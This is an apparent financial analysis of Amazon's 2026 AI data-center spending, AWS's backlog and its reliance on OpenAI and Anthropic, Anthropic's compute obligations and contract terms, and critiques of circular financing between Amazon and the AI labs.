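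Amazon's 2026 spending may exceed even $220 billion. The company spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter and expects to spend "significantly" more in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the earnings call. That brought the nine-month total to about $172 billion. To finish the year at $220 billion, Amazon would have to cut fourth-quarter spending to about $48 billion.

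The spending has used up Amazon's free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex. Amazon reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion for the year to September 30, 2026, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier. Cash from operations rose 29% to $168.3 billion, but net spending on property and equipment reached about $211 billion. Borrowing helped cover the difference. Amazon raised $67.0 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026, up from $0.7 billion in the first half of 2025 (Amazon, 2026).

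The spending is justified if the new data centers earn more over their working lives than they cost to build and run, so negative cash flow doesn't by itself mean that the investment is bad. AWS's operating margin was 39% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. But Amazon spreads the cost of new equipment over several years as depreciation, so profits reflect it only gradually. In the year to June 2026, Amazon bought $173 billion of property and equipment and charged about $75 billion in depreciation and amortization.

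By a rough calculation, the backlog supports a good part of the spending, provided that the customers pay. If the $348 billion of capex for 2025 and 2026 buys assets that last six years on average, Amazon needs about $58 billion a year to recover it. The September 2026 backlog, spread evenly, is worth about $95 billion a year, but that revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and older equipment. The higher spending planned for 2027 will add to the amount Amazon has to recover.

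### Does the shortage of capacity prove the demand?

Amazon's main defense of the spending is that customers take capacity as soon as it is ready. Jassy made this point in 2025, when electrical power was AWS's tightest constraint. CRN reported that AWS had added 3.8 gigawatts in the year to October and planned to add at least another gigawatt in the fourth quarter. In October 2026, Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or over two million a year, and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

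During a shortage, revenue understates demand. If customers want to rent 120 servers and AWS has 100, AWS earns revenue only on the 100. When AWS installs 10 more, customers take them at once. But they would do the same if they had wanted 1,000 servers, so how quickly AWS sells new capacity is evidence of a shortage but little evidence of its size. The backlog provides some evidence of the size, because customers can commit today to servers that AWS will install later.

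A shortage can also inflate the backlog. A customer that needs 50 servers but expects suppliers to fall short may reserve 80, or reserve 50 from each of two suppliers. It may also book years earlier than it otherwise would. Once supply catches up, the customer no longer needs the extra reservations. AWS's bookings for 2027 and 2028 could reflect strong demand, some precautionary booking, or both.

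The evidence is best for Anthropic. When it announced its agreement with AWS, Anthropic said the deal gives it up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity, which is more than AWS added for all its customers in the year to October 2025. Anthropic has also booked capacity from Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term computing on top of its long contracts, which helped turn a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. Anthropic would have had little reason to buy more if it had already reserved more than it needed.

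The purchase is evidence about 2026, however, and most of the capacity in the backlog arrives later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company risks losing customers to competitors if it buys too little capacity and being unable to pay if it buys too much. Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That policy should limit over-booking if Anthropic keeps to it, but the company itself estimates where the 10th percentile lies.

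### How much depends on two customers?

Three announced deals with OpenAI and Anthropic total about $238 billion, equal to 63% of the $378 billion by which Amazon's backlog grew from September 2025 to September 2026. This share is rough because the $238 billion is a gross amount, while the $378 billion is net of commitments that customers used up. If they used up about $65 billion over the year, AWS signed about $443 billion of new commitments, and the three deals made up 54% of them. Both percentages also depend on Amazon having counted each deal in full, and the $238 billion excludes OpenAI's latest agreement, which has no published value.

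The same two customers also account for much of the backlog at Amazon's rivals. In January 2026, Microsoft said that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, equal to two-thirds of Oracle's backlog at the time. Anthropic's amended filing for an initial public offering (IPO) gives minimum commitments to three of the four sellers, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists them.

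| Seller | OpenAI's commitments as a share of backlog | Anthropic's minimum as a share of the autumn 2026 backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 24% ($138 billion of $578 billion, autumn 2026) | about 19% ($110.0 billion) |
| Microsoft | about 45% (end of 2025) | about 7% ($44.9 billion) |
| Google Cloud | no published figure | about 22% ($121.3 billion) |
| Oracle | about 66% ($300 billion of $455 billion, August 2025) | no published figure |

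Except for Microsoft's own 45%, these shares divide a contract's full value by the cloud provider's backlog, so they are slightly too high when the customer has already used some of its commitment. Google and Anthropic amended their agreement in October 2026, after the date of the backlog figure.

The four backlogs depend on the same customers, so they are not independent signs of demand. If OpenAI's growth stalled, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon would all be affected at once. The backlogs add up to almost $2.5 trillion, but although each contract is separate, that total partly counts the same two companies' expectations several times.

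AWS's customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic also committed more. Subtracting those two companies' entire $238 billion from the September 2026 backlog leaves $340 billion, 70% more than the whole backlog a year earlier. Before the large deals, the backlog was growing 22% a year. Longer contracts explain some of the increase, and the $340 billion may include commitments from other large AI developers, but growth on that scale is hard to attribute to OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

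### Can the AI labs pay, and do they have to?

OpenAI signed its first AWS deal in November 2025. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments average about $175 billion a year, almost nine times the annualized revenue it expected.

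Anthropic's finances are easier to examine because it went public in November 2026. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes reported that about $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after September 30, 2026, which is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue of $68 billion at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can meet those payments because it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sean, and then raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

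Anthropic's obligations will be harder to pay after the first year. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030. If this includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the rest averages about $117 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. To hold that ratio, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its current rate. This is possible, since revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, but Anthropic expects growth to slow.

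In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services it had not yet delivered (its remaining performance obligations), roughly a tenth of what Anthropic owes Amazon alone. Many customers can also reduce their use or leave with limited or no notice, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. To meet its commitments, Anthropic wrote in the filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Its commitment in Amazon's backlog is therefore contractual, but it rests on a forecast of demand for Claude.

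Amazon's contract with Anthropic protects Amazon if demand falls modestly short of expectations. Its terms first became public in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon from May 2026 to April 2036 "regardless of actual usage" and must pay any shortfall, subject to certain adjustments and exceptions. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can end the agreement only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

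Anthropic's other suppliers have weaker protection than Amazon. Microsoft's agreement lets Anthropic cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. The SpaceXAI agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, allow either side to end them on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic ran short of money, it could stop paying SpaceXAI about $37 billion a year and still honor its Amazon minimum, which averages $11 billion a year, but it would lose computing power that it needs to serve its customers.

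Sean, who writes for the newsletter Second Order by TKN, called the minimum payments Anthropic owes Google and Amazon "some of the most bankable revenue the clouds hold". Zinner stresses that such terms "do not guarantee that Anthropic will have the money when it is due". If Anthropic grows more slowly than it hoped but stays solvent, Amazon still gets its minimum, but if Anthropic runs out of money, Amazon is left with a claim on a failing company and servers that it must rent to someone else.

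OpenAI's terms are less clear. OpenAI and Amazon announced the value and length of their agreements but did not say whether OpenAI must pay for capacity it does not use, how the payments rise over time, or what happens if the Trainium chips arrive late. US accounting rules require a contract to be enforceable and payment to be probable before the seller can count it, so Amazon must have judged that OpenAI would probably pay. Amazon made that judgment when it signed, and outsiders have no equivalent of Anthropic's filing to check it against.

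### Is Amazon paying its own customers?

Amazon is a large investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Herrera's (2026) *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* reports that Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and has committed up to $15 billion more. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* gives Amazon's investment in OpenAI as $50 billion. Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's services. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, wrote that "true end demand is ridiculously small" and argued that suppliers were funding almost all of the AI industry's customers.

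Some of Amazon's financing is tied directly to its cloud business. The remaining $15 billion for Anthropic becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Anthropic still owes Amazon $6.2 billion in older interest-free loans, which Amazon can recover by reducing what it pays Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

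The arrangement also makes Amazon's free cash flow look better. Free cash flow excludes Amazon's spending on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, which rose from $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025 to $39.8 billion in the first half of 2026. But it includes the labs' payments to AWS, which count as cash from operations. The free cash outflow of $42.4 billion would be larger if it included Amazon's investments in its customers.

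Amazon's profits have benefited even more from its stake in Anthropic. It recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on the stake in the third quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from Anthropic, which was almost twice its operating income for the quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that the roughly $8 billion Amazon had invested by spring 2026 was then worth about $74 billion on paper. These gains are not counted in AWS's revenue or backlog, but if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both the value of its shares and a large part of its backlog.

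Amazon's investments in the two labs come to at most $83 billion, which would cover only a third of the roughly $248 billion they have committed to AWS. The money may matter more in the early years, because the $33 billion for Anthropic would cover three years of its average minimum payments. AWS's revenue from Anthropic could therefore grow for some time even if Anthropic had no paying users.

The best answer to Burry is that Anthropic does have paying users. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later, Zinner reports, it spent 55% of its revenue, which had grown much larger, to $16.3 billion. About 80% of that revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Customers were therefore paying Anthropic more than enough to cover its computing bills, but not enough to cover all its other costs as well.

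The improvement has since stalled. Computing costs rose from about 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58% in the third, when Anthropic bought the extra short-term capacity. Some of Anthropic's revenue also depends on the cloud companies. Cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's supplied 48% of it in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Most of those buyers are presumably outside companies, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use. Burry's claim looks wrong for Anthropic by 2026, but checking it for OpenAI would require figures that OpenAI has not published in the same detail.

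### How much of AWS's business is AI?

AWS's AI business passed an annual revenue run rate of $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when AWS as a whole was at $169 billion. AI was therefore about 15% of AWS's revenue but the main reason for the increase in capex. A skeptic can fairly say that AWS earns the largest part of its income from ordinary computing, storage and databases, so its strong margin is poor evidence of what AI data centers will earn.

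Amazon replies that AI brings in other business. According to 鲍, Jassy argues that customers move their data and applications to AWS partly to use AI with them, and that running AI models increases their use of ordinary computing, storage and networking. Amazon does not publish a figure for this effect, but the growth figures are consistent with it. Amazon says that its AI business at least doubled in a year, so AI accounted for between $12.5 billion and $25 billion of the roughly $46 billion increase in AWS's annual revenue. At least 45% of the growth therefore came from services that Amazon does not count as AI, though customers may have bought some of them to support AI projects.

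Adding the chips business's $25 billion to the AI figure would probably count some revenue twice, since customers rent Amazon's Trainium chips to run AI.

AI makes up a much larger share of the backlog than of AWS's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly 40% of the backlog, and their three deals average about $29 billion a year, more than AWS's whole AI business was earning in mid-2026. Most of this revenue has yet to arrive, so AWS has only a short record of delivering AI capacity on this scale and collecting payment for it. Even if both labs pay in full, six years of payments at that rate would cover less than half of Amazon's $348 billion of capex for 2025 and 2026, before running costs. Some of that capex is for other purposes, but Amazon still needs many other customers to buy AI computing for the spending to pay off.
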